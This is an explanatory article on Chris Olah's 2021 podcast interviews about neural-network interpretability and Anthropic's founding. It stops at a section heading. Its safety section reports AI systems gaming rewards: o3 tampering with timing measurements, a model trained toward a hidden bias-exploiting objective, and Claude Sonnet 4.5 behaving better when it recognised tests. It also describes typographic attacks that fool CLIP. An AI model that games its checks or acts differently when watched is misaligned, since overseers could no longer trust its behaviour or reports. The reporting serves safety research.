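# Chris Olah's two 2021 interviews on the 80,000 Hours Podcast

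## The two episodes and the basics of looking inside a neural network

Chris Olah is a machine-learning researcher who studies what happens inside neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI. In August 2021 the 80,000 Hours Podcast published two long interviews with him. He had recently left OpenAI, where he had led a research team, and was helping to start Anthropic, a new AI company focused on the safety of large models. Researchers in his field, now called mechanistic interpretability, explain a network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute.

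The interviewer was Rob Wiblin, then head of research at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to use their careers to tackle what it considers the world's most pressing problems. Episode 107, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, came out on 4 August and runs a little over three hours. It covers Olah's technical work and his case for Anthropic. Episode 108, Wiblin and Harris's *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (2021), followed on 11 August. It is about half as long and covers his career and his advice for others.

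According to 80,000 Hours, AI systems in the summer of 2021 could write passable essays and solid computer code, identify plants, and win at the video game Starcraft 2. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and more than a billion people use it.

### How the recordings fit together

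The producer, Keiran Harris, cut episode 107 together from several sessions, so Wiblin warns listeners that the sound changes a few times. In one session, Wiblin says an article from March 2021 came out "a couple of weeks ago", so that session probably dates from late March or early April. Another took place just after Anthropic's public launch, when the company had vacancies on its website.

The career episode came out second but seems to contain the earliest material. Wiblin introduces Olah as a founder of "a new AI lab", which he doesn't name, and Olah says this is his first podcast. At the end, however, Wiblin thanks him for "coming back", so the closing part may come from a later session. They probably recorded the discussion of Olah's career first, before Anthropic's name was public, but neither says so outright.

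Before these interviews, people knew Olah's views mostly from his own writing or from other people's accounts. In the post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, evhub (2019) tried to teach readers to think about the subject as Olah does.

### A program that nobody wrote

A neural network is a great deal of simple arithmetic in layers. Its unit is the neuron, which takes in numbers and puts out one number. In a network for images, the neurons of the first layer take in the pixels, as amounts of red, green and blue. The neurons of each later layer take in the outputs of the layer before, and the last layer's outputs are the answer, for instance one score for each kind of object that the network can label. Every connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly the first affects the second. A typical neuron computes

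output = max(0, w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is one more adjustable number. With a positive weight, activity in the earlier neuron pushes the later one up. With a negative weight it holds the later one down. The "max" turns any total below zero into zero. Researchers say that a neuron "fires" when its output is high.

The weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them. It runs an example through the network, measures how wrong the answer is, calculates which small change to each weight would have made the answer less wrong, and shifts all the weights a little in those directions. It repeats this, typically over millions of examples. In a quick summary for listeners, Wiblin said that training decides which neurons connect to which. Olah corrected him, explaining that the connections usually stay fixed and only the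 weights change.

Olah says one puzzle has obsessed him since he was 19. No one knows how to directly write a program that classifies images or translates text as well as a trained network does, though people have tried hard. Yet people can write a training program that produces such a network. Olah told 80,000 Hours that in any other area, you would expect it to be harder to build a system that builds something than to build the thing itself. He finds it strange that more people are not bothered by this. He said that if an alien organism with the same abilities landed on Earth, biologists would be fighting each other for the chance to study it.

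Olah gave two motives, safety and curiosity. Testing covers only the cases someone thought to test, and a network can give right answers for bad reasons. In a prompt he wrote for a 2021 call for research proposals from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he described the aim as being able to turn trained networks back into algorithms people can understand, so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had anticipated.

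### Two dead ends, then single neurons

By 2021 Olah had worked on the puzzle, on and off, for about seven years. He told 80,000 Hours that a lot of what he tried had failed, often for reasons that were obvious in retrospect, and he named two of the failures.

One used topology, the mathematics of shapes under bending and stretching. In this picture, each layer of a network bends the space containing the data, until the cat pictures end up on one side and the dog pictures on the other. Olah found that this approach does not scale beyond the most trivial systems.

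The other was dimensionality reduction. A layer of 500 neurons turns each image into a list of 500 numbers. Dimensionality reduction shortens each list to two or three numbers, so that a researcher can plot the images as points and see which ones are close together. Olah said this "doesn't work super well either, at least for me", but did not elaborate. A plausible reason is that the plot can show that a layer places dogs far from cars, but not the steps the network took to separate them.

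Olah calls the approach he settled on "almost stupidly simple". It involves finding out what each neuron does and how the neurons connect, then working out how the network's behaviour follows from that. He compares neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its code. A line of code such as z = 3x − 2y means little to a reader who does not know what x and y hold, but once she knows, she can follow the calculation. Olah claims that researchers can likewise read algorithms off a network's weights once they know what the neurons stand for.

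The comparison also explains why papers often show the weights of a network's first layer but almost never those of any other. The first layer's inputs are red, green and blue, so its weights are easy to interpret. Olah thinks researchers ignored the weights in later layers because they didn't know what was going into them or coming out. The comparison does make networks seem a little tidier than they are, because a programmer normally uses a variable for one thing, while some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity.

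### Feature visualization

So the method depends on finding out what a neuron in the middle of a network responds to. The obvious way is to run many photographs through the network and keep the ones that make the neuron fire most. Olah calls these dataset examples and likens the approach to neuroscience. Its weakness is that a photograph shows several things at once. If a neuron's top pictures all show dogs on grass, it could be responding to the fur, the snout or the grass.

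Feature visualization gets around this by making an image from scratch. It goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a neuron, and start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the trained network and read off the neuron's output.
3. Calculate, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise that output.
4. Change all the pixels a little in the directions that raise it.
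5. Repeat until the neuron fires very strongly.

Training uses the same calculation to change the weights while the examples stay fixed. Here, it changes the image instead, and the weights stay fixed. If a(x) is the neuron's output for image x, each round replaces x with x + s·∇a(x), where ∇a(x) is the list of answers from step 3 and s is a small step size.

Olah argues that the method separates correlation from causation. The starting noise contains no dog or lawn, so whatever appears in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire. This basically holds, although researchers usually have to add constraints to keep the result from turning into meaningless static, and the constraints also affect the picture. When Olah applied the technique to whole categories of object, the images for "barbell" included arms. Many photographs of barbells have arms in them, but the photographs alone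 couldn't show whether the arms affected the network's answer. The generated images showed that the network was partly using the arms to recognise the barbell.

That finding came out of DeepDream, a 2015 Google project remembered for its hallucinatory pictures full of "dog slugs". Alexander Mordvintsev, a colleague of Olah's at Google, discovered the effect, and Olah dropped everything else he was doing after hearing him give a talk about it. DeepDream works on a whole layer at once. Wherever the layer's neurons begin to fire, the program changes the image to make them fire more. The pictures were hugely popular, and psychologists and neuroscientists wrote to ask for help explaining what people see on drugs. Olah told 80,000 Hours that he feels a little sad about the episode, because all the attention came before he and his colleagues understood what they had found. He compares it to a stage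 in the invention of the microscope when somebody must have held up a distorted piece of glass and noticed that parts of the view looked bigger. He compares feature visualization, which he and others developed afterwards, to the proper lens.

Feature visualizations still have lurid colours, and Wiblin asked why a neuron for fur would not produce something that looks like a cat. Olah said the main reason is that the image is a superstimulus, the most extreme version of whatever the neuron responds to. Some neurons that respond to lines also fire more when the colours on the two sides differ, whatever those colours are. Another reason is that engineers often shift the hues of training images at random to make a network more robust, which leaves it less sensitive to exact colour. Olah treats a feature visualization as a "useful clue", but it does not show what typically activates the neuron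 in photographs.

He also uses the images as names. One neuron in the network he studied most is labeled mixed4c:447, which is hard to remember, so researchers use a small generated picture of a car in their diagrams instead. OpenAI hosted a website, Microscope, where anyone could look up these images for each neuron. Biologists have no real equivalent, because no two animals are identical down to the cell, while any number of researchers can examine exactly the same network.

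### The dog-head circuit

All this gives a researcher a list of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a change of colour or a car. It usually corresponds to a single neuron. A circuit is a group of features and the weights between them, which together carry out a computation. Wiblin first understood a circuit as what assembles features into the overall picture. Olah gave a narrower definition, describing a circuit as "a partial program" that builds later features from earlier ones.

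His favourite example comes from InceptionV1, a Google network that sorts photographs into categories, many of them breeds of dog. It has two paths for detecting dog heads, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. At every step, each path refines the detection of heads that face its way and inhibits the other path. At the end, the two paths join in a neuron that fires for a dog's head facing either way.

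A made-up example shows what the inhibition does. Suppose a photograph contains 5 units of evidence for a left-facing head and 2 for a right-facing one, and that each path gives evidence for its own direction a weight of +1 and evidence for the other direction a weight of −1. The left path then gives 5 − 2 = 3. The right path gives 2 − 5 = −3, which the max turns into 0. The final neuron adds the two and gets 3. If the photograph is flipped, the two paths swap values and the final neuron still gets 3, so it responds to the head regardless of direction. For a jumble of dog parts with 4 units of evidence each way, both paths give 0, and so does the final neuron. Without the negative weights, its total would be 8, more than the 7 it would get for the real dog. Olah explains the inhibition by saying that a dog's head can only face one way or the other, and that the network stores this fact in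 the negative weights.

This account is much easier to check than a general remark that "the network recognises dogs by their shape". It specifies which neurons should fire for a given photograph, and it implies that flipping the photograph should move the activity from one path to the other. Olah described the circuit from memory and gave no measurements, so the interview by itself is weak evidence that the real weights are as tidy as his description. He said that understanding a few neurons and their connections comes down to basic maths and logic, but acknowledged that in 2021 such accounts covered only a small part of the model.

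## The first interview on circuits and whether they scale to large models

Olah had more evidence for the dog-head circuit than he mentioned in the interview. In the slides for a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) reported that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that face right. By then, his team had analysed thousands of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons. They felt they understood about 3,000 quite well, including around 80% of the neurons in the early layers. They best understood a family of ten neurons that respond to curves.

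### Ten neurons for curves

Each of the ten neurons fires most for a curve at one orientation, and less and less as the curve turns away from that orientation. Nobody had trained InceptionV1 to find curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) uses these neurons as a test case because researchers disagreed about whether neurons track anything meaningful. Curves are easy to draw, and these neurons are only a few layers from the pixels.

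Most of the tests with photographs used one neuron, 3b:379. Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the program rewarded variety in the images. Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired for each. His categories were curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images with no curve. When the neuron fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a curve.

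The reverse is less clear. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and it seems to have fired weakly or not at all on most of the images that count as curves. The authors attribute this at least partly to labelling mistakes and to the rarity of clear curves. Cammarata had looked at so many images that he began to see afterimages. When they weighted each image by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%. That fits a curve detector, but much of the rest has to be explained as noise or labelling error.

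Drawn curves gave cleaner results. A program varied their orientation and radius, and the best ones raised neurons' output by up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, which grew stronger as the corner became rounder. But barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the output by several standard deviations, so the detectors are fragile.

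The most demanding test was to build the neurons by hand. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how the network builds curve detectors from line and edge detectors, then made their own version. According to Olah's slides, a small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The handmade detectors responded to drawn curves roughly as the originals did.

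Olah told 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit anyone had understood this carefully had about 50,000 parameters. He said researchers could also replace part of a network with a rebuilt version. This is strong evidence that their account of the weights is right, because a mistaken one would probably produce neurons that fire for the wrong things. But a match between the rebuilt and original neurons on drawn curves doesn't rule out that the originals do something more on photographs.

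### Universality

Olah's argument that this work applies beyond one old image classifier depends on universality, the conjecture that different networks learn the same features and circuits. He compares it to anatomy, which would be a dull subject if species didn't share organs such as the heart.

Wiblin asked whether the networks look alike only because researchers keep training them on the same images of cats and dogs. Olah replied that many of the same early features form in networks trained on Places, a collection of photographs of buildings and scenes. The later layers differ more. Networks trained on Places have neurons for the viewing angle of a building, and lack the many dog neurons found in the other networks.

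His favourite evidence was a feature he had never heard anyone predict. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 neurons in InceptionV1 that fire when one side of their patch of the image is finely textured, with sharp transitions (high-frequency), and the other is smooth or out of focus (low-frequency). For example, they fire at a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background. The network uses these neurons mostly to find the boundaries of objects.

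The researchers found similar neurons in three other networks, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, at similar depths, between 29% and 33% of the way through. They also found some candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on Places. The wiring follows the same pattern in each network they analysed. One group of earlier neurons responds to fine texture and another to smooth areas, and the detector is excited by one group on one side and by the other group on the opposite side. Olah told 80,000 Hours that networks are "literally learning the same weights", which goes a bit further than the evidence. The evidence is for the same arrangement of weights, in networks that all process photographs in broadly the same way.

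The strong version of the conjecture predicts that brains contain these detectors as well, which was a guess in 2021. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, have since found something similar in mice. They recorded thousands of neurons while awake mice looked at 5,100 photographs, and trained a neural network to predict each neuron's response. For each neuron, they used this network to generate 20 images that should all excite it strongly but differ from one another as much as possible. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons responded on average about 75% as strongly as they did to their single best image.

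The images showed that many neurons have a divided field of view, in which one part prefers a fixed pattern and the other responds to almost any crop of a certain texture. In about three quarters of the neurons they analysed, the texture part preferred higher frequencies. Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors. The result is a partial success for Olah's conjecture, because the frequency preferences come from images generated with the model, which is itself a convolutional network like InceptionV1, and nobody has shown that the mouse neurons are wired like the artificial ones.

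### Doubts about rigour and the example of neuroscience

A colleague Olah respected once told him that all interpretability research was "bullshit". Olah thinks few people would go that far, but he accepts that the field has not agreed on what it means to understand a network. Some researchers want a numerical score for how interpretable a network is. Others, closer to human-computer interaction, ask users whether an explanation helped them or improved their predictions.

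Olah thinks qualitative and quantitative results are both valid, but he prefers to ask whether a statement about the network is true and whether an experiment could show it to be false. He distrusts summary statistics because data sets with the same means and standard deviations can look completely different when plotted, as the four in Anscombe's quartet do. He also points out that seeing cells through a microscope for the first time was an important qualitative result.

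The work on curves meets this standard well, since each test could have produced the opposite result. But clear results for one family of neurons are only weak evidence about the rest of the network, and Cammarata and his colleagues chose curves partly because they are easy to study.

Wiblin's other doubt was that neuroscience still can't explain the brain after many decades of work by far more people. Olah agreed that this was a real concern, but replied that neuroscientists can usually record only a few neurons for a limited number of stimuli, while he can read every neuron's response to any image, and every weight. Vision networks also run copies of the same neuron at every position in the image, which he estimated might leave 10,000 times fewer distinct neurons to study than in a comparable biological network. These are big advantages, but they mostly make the data easier to get, and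 researchers still have to work out what it means.

### The arithmetic of scale

Olah told 80,000 Hours that scale was the objection that scared him most. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, had 175 billion parameters:

175,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 3,500,000

So the model is 3.5 million times the size of the best-understood circuit. Olah hoped to close part of the gap with what he calls motifs, patterns that recur throughout a network. The most useful was symmetry. Curve detectors are rotated copies of one another with correspondingly rotated weights, so a researcher who understands one has understood them all. In the curve circuit this cut the work by a factor of 50. He also thought that if the stakes were high enough, society might employ 1,000 people to audit a network, much as many people now work on internet security. Put together, this gives:

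3,500,000 ÷ 50 = 70,000 units, or 70 for each auditor

The estimate of 70 units per auditor, which sounds feasible, understates the work. The curve circuit had already benefited from the 50-fold saving, so its 50,000 parameters amounted to only about 1,000 independent ones. Each of the 70,000 units would contain 50,000 independent parameters, making it about 50 times as much work as the curve circuit. Each auditor would therefore have as much work as auditing about 3,500 curve circuits.

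*Curve Detectors* gives an idea of how long such a job takes. The team expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. Even at one week per job, 3,500 jobs would take one auditor 67 years. But the team spent much of that time inventing methods that others can reuse, and says it understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance. An audit limited to the basics would be far quicker but would miss more.

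The calculation also assumes that the rest of the network is as symmetrical as the curve circuit. Curves can point in any direction, so rotated copies are natural, but a language model's knowledge of French history has no obvious equivalent to rotation.

It also assumes that understanding each circuit adds up to understanding the whole network. Andrade (2025) pruned a vision network to find the circuit for each category of image. The circuits kept 90.9% of the full network's accuracy on average, but each still took up roughly half the network, and they shared many of their connections. If that is typical, an auditor has to keep each circuit in mind while studying the others.

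Olah also thought features often become crisper in better models, because a weak model is limited to muddled abstractions. The most rigorous evidence he could cite was Jacob Hilton's finding that features became easier to interpret as the training data became more diverse.

He also hoped to find larger structures, comparable to tissues in the body. An auditor worried about manipulation could then concentrate on the part of a model that handles social reasoning, just as a doctor treating a heart problem doesn't need to examine the foot. The shared wiring that Andrade found makes isolating such parts look harder, at least in vision networks.

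Olah liked automation least of the options, partly as a matter of taste, since he likes the idea of humans understanding things. He also worried that most proposals combined immature ideas about circuits with immature ideas about alignment, which gave them many ways to fail. He still considered automation "a good fallback".

When asked how confident he was overall, Olah put the odds of success at more than 50% and added that he was "probably slightly delusionally optimistic". He didn't expect the 2021 method to work unchanged, and said that simply scaling it up was not what he would bet on most. Given the arithmetic, his phrase seems a fair description of anyone who did expect it to work unchanged.

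### Polysemanticity and superposition

The curve circuit was also a favourable case because its neurons seem to do one job each, while many others do several. Wiblin's example was a neuron that responds to both cars and the Queen of England. Olah said such neurons make a circuit harder to follow and leave researchers less sure that they have found everything in it. A feature might even be spread so thinly over many neurons that researchers examining them one at a time would miss it.

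He didn't know the cause in 2021. One theory was that networks lack space, and this is now the leading explanation. In this explanation, called superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading them over combinations of neurons. The March 2020 article *Zoom In* had already defined a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in a layer.

A made-up example shows how three features can share two neurons. Suppose, for simplicity, that the neurons' outputs can be negative, and that the features are three arrows 120 degrees apart:

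A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the outputs by that feature's arrow and adding up the results. If only A is present, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. The "max" step turns the negatives into zero, so the answer is correct. If A and B are both present, they interfere, and the reading for each is only 0.5. The trick works well as long as features rarely occur together. In 2022 Olah and colleagues at Anthropic showed that small networks learn to pack features this way when they are rare enough.

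In the interview, Olah had wondered whether one could "unfold" a network into a larger one without polysemanticity. Sparse autoencoders are close to that idea. They rewrite a layer's outputs x as

x ≈ b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + …

where b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature and each f is how strongly that feature is present. There are usually several times as many features as neurons. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction of x and penalises large values of f, so most features are absent most of the time. In 2023 two research groups used the method to extract interpretable features from language models, and in 2024 Anthropic extracted millions from one of its commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet.

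In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to the network where the circuits work began. The network's ten curve neurons did not respond to some orientations. Cammarata and his colleagues had noticed these gaps and thought that "double curve" neurons, which respond to two different orientations, helped to fill them. Gorton's autoencoder found additional curve features in the gaps. It also split one double curve neuron into two ordinary curve features and a remaining double curve feature. When she raised the sparsity penalty, the double curve feature shrank and the two ordinary ones grew, which suggests that the double curve feature was an artifact of the method.

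Gorton presents these as examples, not a systematic survey. Still, they show that Olah's worry was justified, because the most carefully studied family in the most carefully studied network had members that nobody could see by looking at single neurons.

### Circuits in language models

When he spoke to Wiblin, Olah had only just moved from studying image models to language models. His team had reverse engineered a couple of simple circuits related to "meta-learning", and he said it "seems quite easy". These were probably early versions of induction heads, which Anthropic described in detail in 2022. Induction heads are a type of attention head, a part of a language model that carries information from earlier words to later ones. If a text contains the name "Keiran Harris" and later the word "Keiran" again, an induction head finds the word that followed the first "Keiran" and makes the model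 more likely to predict "Harris" next. Anthropic had good evidence that these heads cause much of small models' ability to learn from earlier text, but its evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, is the closest thing to Olah's original programme in a large model. The researchers trained a substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, that used 30 million sparse features in place of its polysemantic neurons. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, and drew the strongest links as a graph. They then tested the graph by changing features inside the real model.

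One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas becoming active as an intermediate step toward the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This replacement is the same kind of causal test as removing the dog-head detector.

Circuit tracing has considerable limits. The team got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours to analyze. Each graph also explains only one answer to one prompt, while the curve circuit describes what the weights do for any image. This narrower goal is part of the reason circuit tracing can be used on much larger models.

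Automation has come further than Olah's lack of enthusiasm for it would suggest. By 2023 a pruning program could recover a circuit that researchers had earlier found by hand in a small language model. That year OpenAI also used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of more than 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and to score how well the explanations predicted the neurons' behaviour. Most scored poorly, so the main obstacle was now the quality of the explanations rather than the speed of producing them.

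Even the scores can be misleading. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a common method averages the interpretability of randomly chosen features, so an autoencoder can score well even if the features that fire most often make little sense. Olah's complaint about summary statistics applies almost exactly to this method.

### The dispute over full reverse engineering

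The DeepMind team had worked on sparse autoencoders for some time, and in 2025 it tested whether they were useful for a practical job, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. It compared them with linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on the model's internal numbers. The team was particularly interested in requests unlike those in the training data, where features that capture the real concept ought to help. The autoencoders did worse than the probes, which also need much less compute.

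Smith and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders would not be "a game-changer for interpretability", and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. But they found the method fairly helpful for spotting misleading correlations in poor datasets, and kept it as one tool among others. Later in 2025 the team stopped treating full reverse engineering as its main goal and turned to narrower problems where it could measure progress.

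How damaging this result is depends on what one wants from interpretability. Olah said in 2021 that the question was whether a statement about a network is true, and a true account of a mechanism can perform worse than a crude classifier on a particular task. But if autoencoder features were the variables the model computes with, they should probably have done better on unfamiliar requests. The result is some evidence that the features omit or distort information the model represents, and not only that they are inconvenient to use.

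To settle the larger argument directly, Olah had proposed in his 2020 slides to "fully understand" just one neural network, even if it took immense effort. InceptionV1 was his obvious candidate, and four years later Gorton was still finding new curve detectors in it.

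## The first interview on safety and the case for founding Anthropic

Olah, who distrusted testing, told 80,000 Hours he feared that a model might do the right thing only to collect reward from its trainers, and then do something else when the situation changed. He thought the language models of 2021 already showed a mild version of the problem. Rephrasing a question could turn a correct answer into a wrong one, even when the model seemed to have learned the right answer. He most wanted to catch "unknown unknowns", faults that no tester had thought of.

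### What turned up inside CLIP

His main example was CLIP, a model that OpenAI announced in January 2021. CLIP learns by working out which captions belong to which images, so anyone can use it to sort pictures into new categories by writing a caption for each one. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), which Olah worked on while still at OpenAI, examines the last layers of the part of CLIP that processes images. It describes multimodal neurons, which respond to one subject in several forms. One neuron fires for spiders, the written word "spider", and Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. Neuroscientists had reported similar neurons in people in 2005, including one that responded to photographs, drawings and the name of the actress Halle Berry.

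Other neurons tracked age, gender, religion, disability, pregnancy and parenthood. One fired most strongly for words like "depression" and "anxiety" and more weakly for stressed or sad faces, and scenes of sport and exercise inhibited it most. Olah said there was a neuron for almost every trait covered by US anti-discrimination law. Researchers in 2021 were alert to bias about race and gender, but few would have thought to check whether a model treats people differently because of a child's drawing in the background.

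Having a neuron for a trait doesn't show that a model discriminates. Olah didn't want to remove even the neuron for offensive content, since it might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that rebuts it. The way CLIP combines its neurons is more worrying. Goh and colleagues found that an image neuron for Asian culture supported the caption "I feel pressured", and one for overweight people supported "I feel confident". They did not measure how often such associations changed CLIP's answers.

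Olah was also struck that about 5% of the last layer dealt with geography, which he would not have guessed "in a hundred years". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* puts the share at 2.5% if a neuron's five strongest words must all be geographic, about 4% on a fairly conservative count, and up to 8% on a loose one. All of these figures support his advice to look at what is there before deciding what to look for.

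As with the curve detectors, though, looking at single neurons missed part of what the model represented. OpenAI mentioned in its summary of the work that CLIP could often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, yet the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. Failing to find a neuron for something therefore doesn't rule out that the model represents it, and an auditor would often need to rule that out.

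Olah also thought the resemblance to human neurons should be a small red flag that networks might suffer. He considered this a serious concern because nobody would see the suffering happening on a server. In 2025 Anthropic started a research programme on model welfare and let some of its models end abusive conversations, but nobody knows whether any model can suffer.

### The apple labelled "iPod"

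CLIP reads text in images, and the same neurons respond to a word and to the thing it names. The researchers therefore wondered whether handwriting could fool the model. When they stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. According to Gizmodo, it was more confident in this answer than in its correct answer without the label.

To test such "typographic attacks", the team printed a word in eight places on each of 1,000 photographs and counted how often CLIP switched to the answer they wanted. The text changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels.

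| Printed text | Intended wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

An arbitrary word would probably do worse, because the team had searched for words that worked.

Olah thought people were overestimating the danger and said he wouldn't be surprised if there was a relatively easy solution. He valued the result mainly as a check on the research. It is easy to fool yourself about what a neuron does, so if an interpretation leads to a concrete prediction about behaviour that comes true, that is good evidence that you understood something.

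The apple is a slightly weak example of this. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, suggested the attacks after the team found that it was using text to classify images, and that finding could lead someone to try labeling an apple without studying individual neurons. The dollar signs are better evidence because the researchers found a neuron that fires for both piggy banks and "$", and then used dollar signs to make CLIP mislabel other images as piggy banks.

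OpenAI took the danger more seriously than Olah did, calling the attacks "far from simply an academic concern". The problem has persisted. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on attacks against household robots, cites a benchmark of 99 image-and-text models in which misleading text cut accuracy by an average of 26%.

Wiblin asked whether interpretability had ever helped make a model work better. Olah said it had caught things worth worrying about, but he knew of no compelling case in which that had led to a fix. There is one now, and it concerns this very fault. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, worked on later versions of CLIP, in which attention heads carry information from patches of the image to a summary that the model uses for its answer. They found that information about the object builds up gradually through the layers, while information about the printed word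 appears abruptly in the second half. They then gave every head a score:

score = attention to patches containing text ÷ attention to all patches

added up over 10,000 photographs with text along the bottom. Starting with the highest score, they tried switching heads off one at a time. They kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on mislabelled images, and stopped once accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by 1%, or after ten heads in a row had failed to help.

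This improved accuracy on one set of mislabelled images by up to 22.06%, while reducing accuracy on the ordinary versions by less than 1%. It required no retraining, and at most about a tenth of the heads had to be removed. Olah's guess about an easy solution looks fairly good, although the repaired model is worse at reading. That may be fine for diagnosing skin lesions, one of the uses Hufe and colleagues tested, but not for a model that has to read street signs. The researchers also knew in advance which fault they were looking for, so their success is not much evidence that interpretability can deal with unknown unknowns.

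### What partial understanding would be worth

Olah described how interpretability could help with safety at several levels of success. At best, researchers would understand everything inside a very powerful system and could be confident that it wasn't lying to or manipulating them. People might also use such a system as a kind of microscope to learn about the world. If that proved too ambitious, researchers might still understand one critical part, such as social reasoning, well enough to tell whether the model was being manipulative at that moment. Failing that, they might catch some faults some of the time and be able to retrain the model, which he compared to a "mulligan", a second shot in golf. Even an unreliable method could show society how common such faults were in weaker systems before stronger ones arrived.

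A made-up example shows what a mulligan is worth. Suppose half of all training runs produce a dangerous model, and inspection catches 60% of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm. The developer retrains whenever it finds a problem. The chance that the model it finally releases is dangerous is then

(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

That is much better than 50%, but Wiblin pointed out that it wouldn't reassure someone who thinks a single failure could be catastrophic. Olah replied that he still hoped to catch all the problems, and that governments and companies would find it much easier to coordinate around concrete examples of unsafe systems than around an abstract risk. The calculation assumes that each retraining gives an independent result. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until the inspection finds nothing may end up with a model whose faults the inspection can't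 detect.

Inspectors have since had some success in finding faults they didn't already know about. In March 2025 Anthropic described an exercise in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known biases in the systems that score answers during training. It then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, failed. This is encouraging, but the teams knew that something was wrong and the training data helped them a lot, so their success wasn't due to interpretability alone.

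Later in 2025 Anthropic used interpretability in its pre-release checks of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found internal features linked to recognising that a situation was a test. When they suppressed these features, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. Olah had feared that a model might behave well for a bad reason like this.

Anthropic was training models to write code, and Olah also thought that a model rewarded for solving tasks might look for a security hole that gave it extra reward, though he called this very speculative. By 2025, researchers were regularly seeing milder versions of this behavior. For example, the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's o3 had tampered with the timing of a program it was supposed to speed up.

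All this is still far from the assurance Olah hoped for. In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. If so, the reassurance will weaken as the models become more capable. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

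### Three arguments for training large models

When Olah described Anthropic to Wiblin, it had 17 people and no office. 80,000 Hours called it a "$100 million research company", and it was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on computing. It was a for-profit public benefit corporation whose charter let it put a stated mission ahead of shareholder value. It planned to train large models, which Olah thought were probably the greatest source of AI risk in the foreseeable future, and to study their safety at the same time.

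His main argument was that large models were coming anyway, and that they differ in kind from small ones. You can't study lying, for example, in a model that struggles to produce coherent text. Researchers who don't train large models themselves have to wait for someone else's, a delay he estimated at one to three years. A team inside a company that trains them, but without close ties to the trainers, might wait six months to a year. Academic labs were worst placed, with few chips and little experience of even moderately large models.

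The delay has shrunk for models that anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. That weakens the argument considerably but doesn't remove it, because outsiders still need the hardware and engineers to run such a model, and they can't study models that companies keep to themselves.

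Olah also responded to people who think deep learning is so dangerous that no amount of care will help. If they're right, he said, the world probably needs something drastic, such as a moratorium on models above a certain size, and governments won't agree to that without compelling evidence. He didn't see how anyone could get that evidence without working on large models. But a company may be reluctant to publish the strongest evidence against its own products. This was easier to overlook in 2021, when Anthropic had no products. In its 2026 review, METR said it thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version.

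The remaining argument concerned the benefits of AI. Olah was very upset about factory farming and global poverty, and thought that failing to use AI against such problems could be as bad as letting AI go wrong. This is a reason for someone to build advanced AI, but it has little bearing on whether the world needed another company to do so.

### Testing the multiplier

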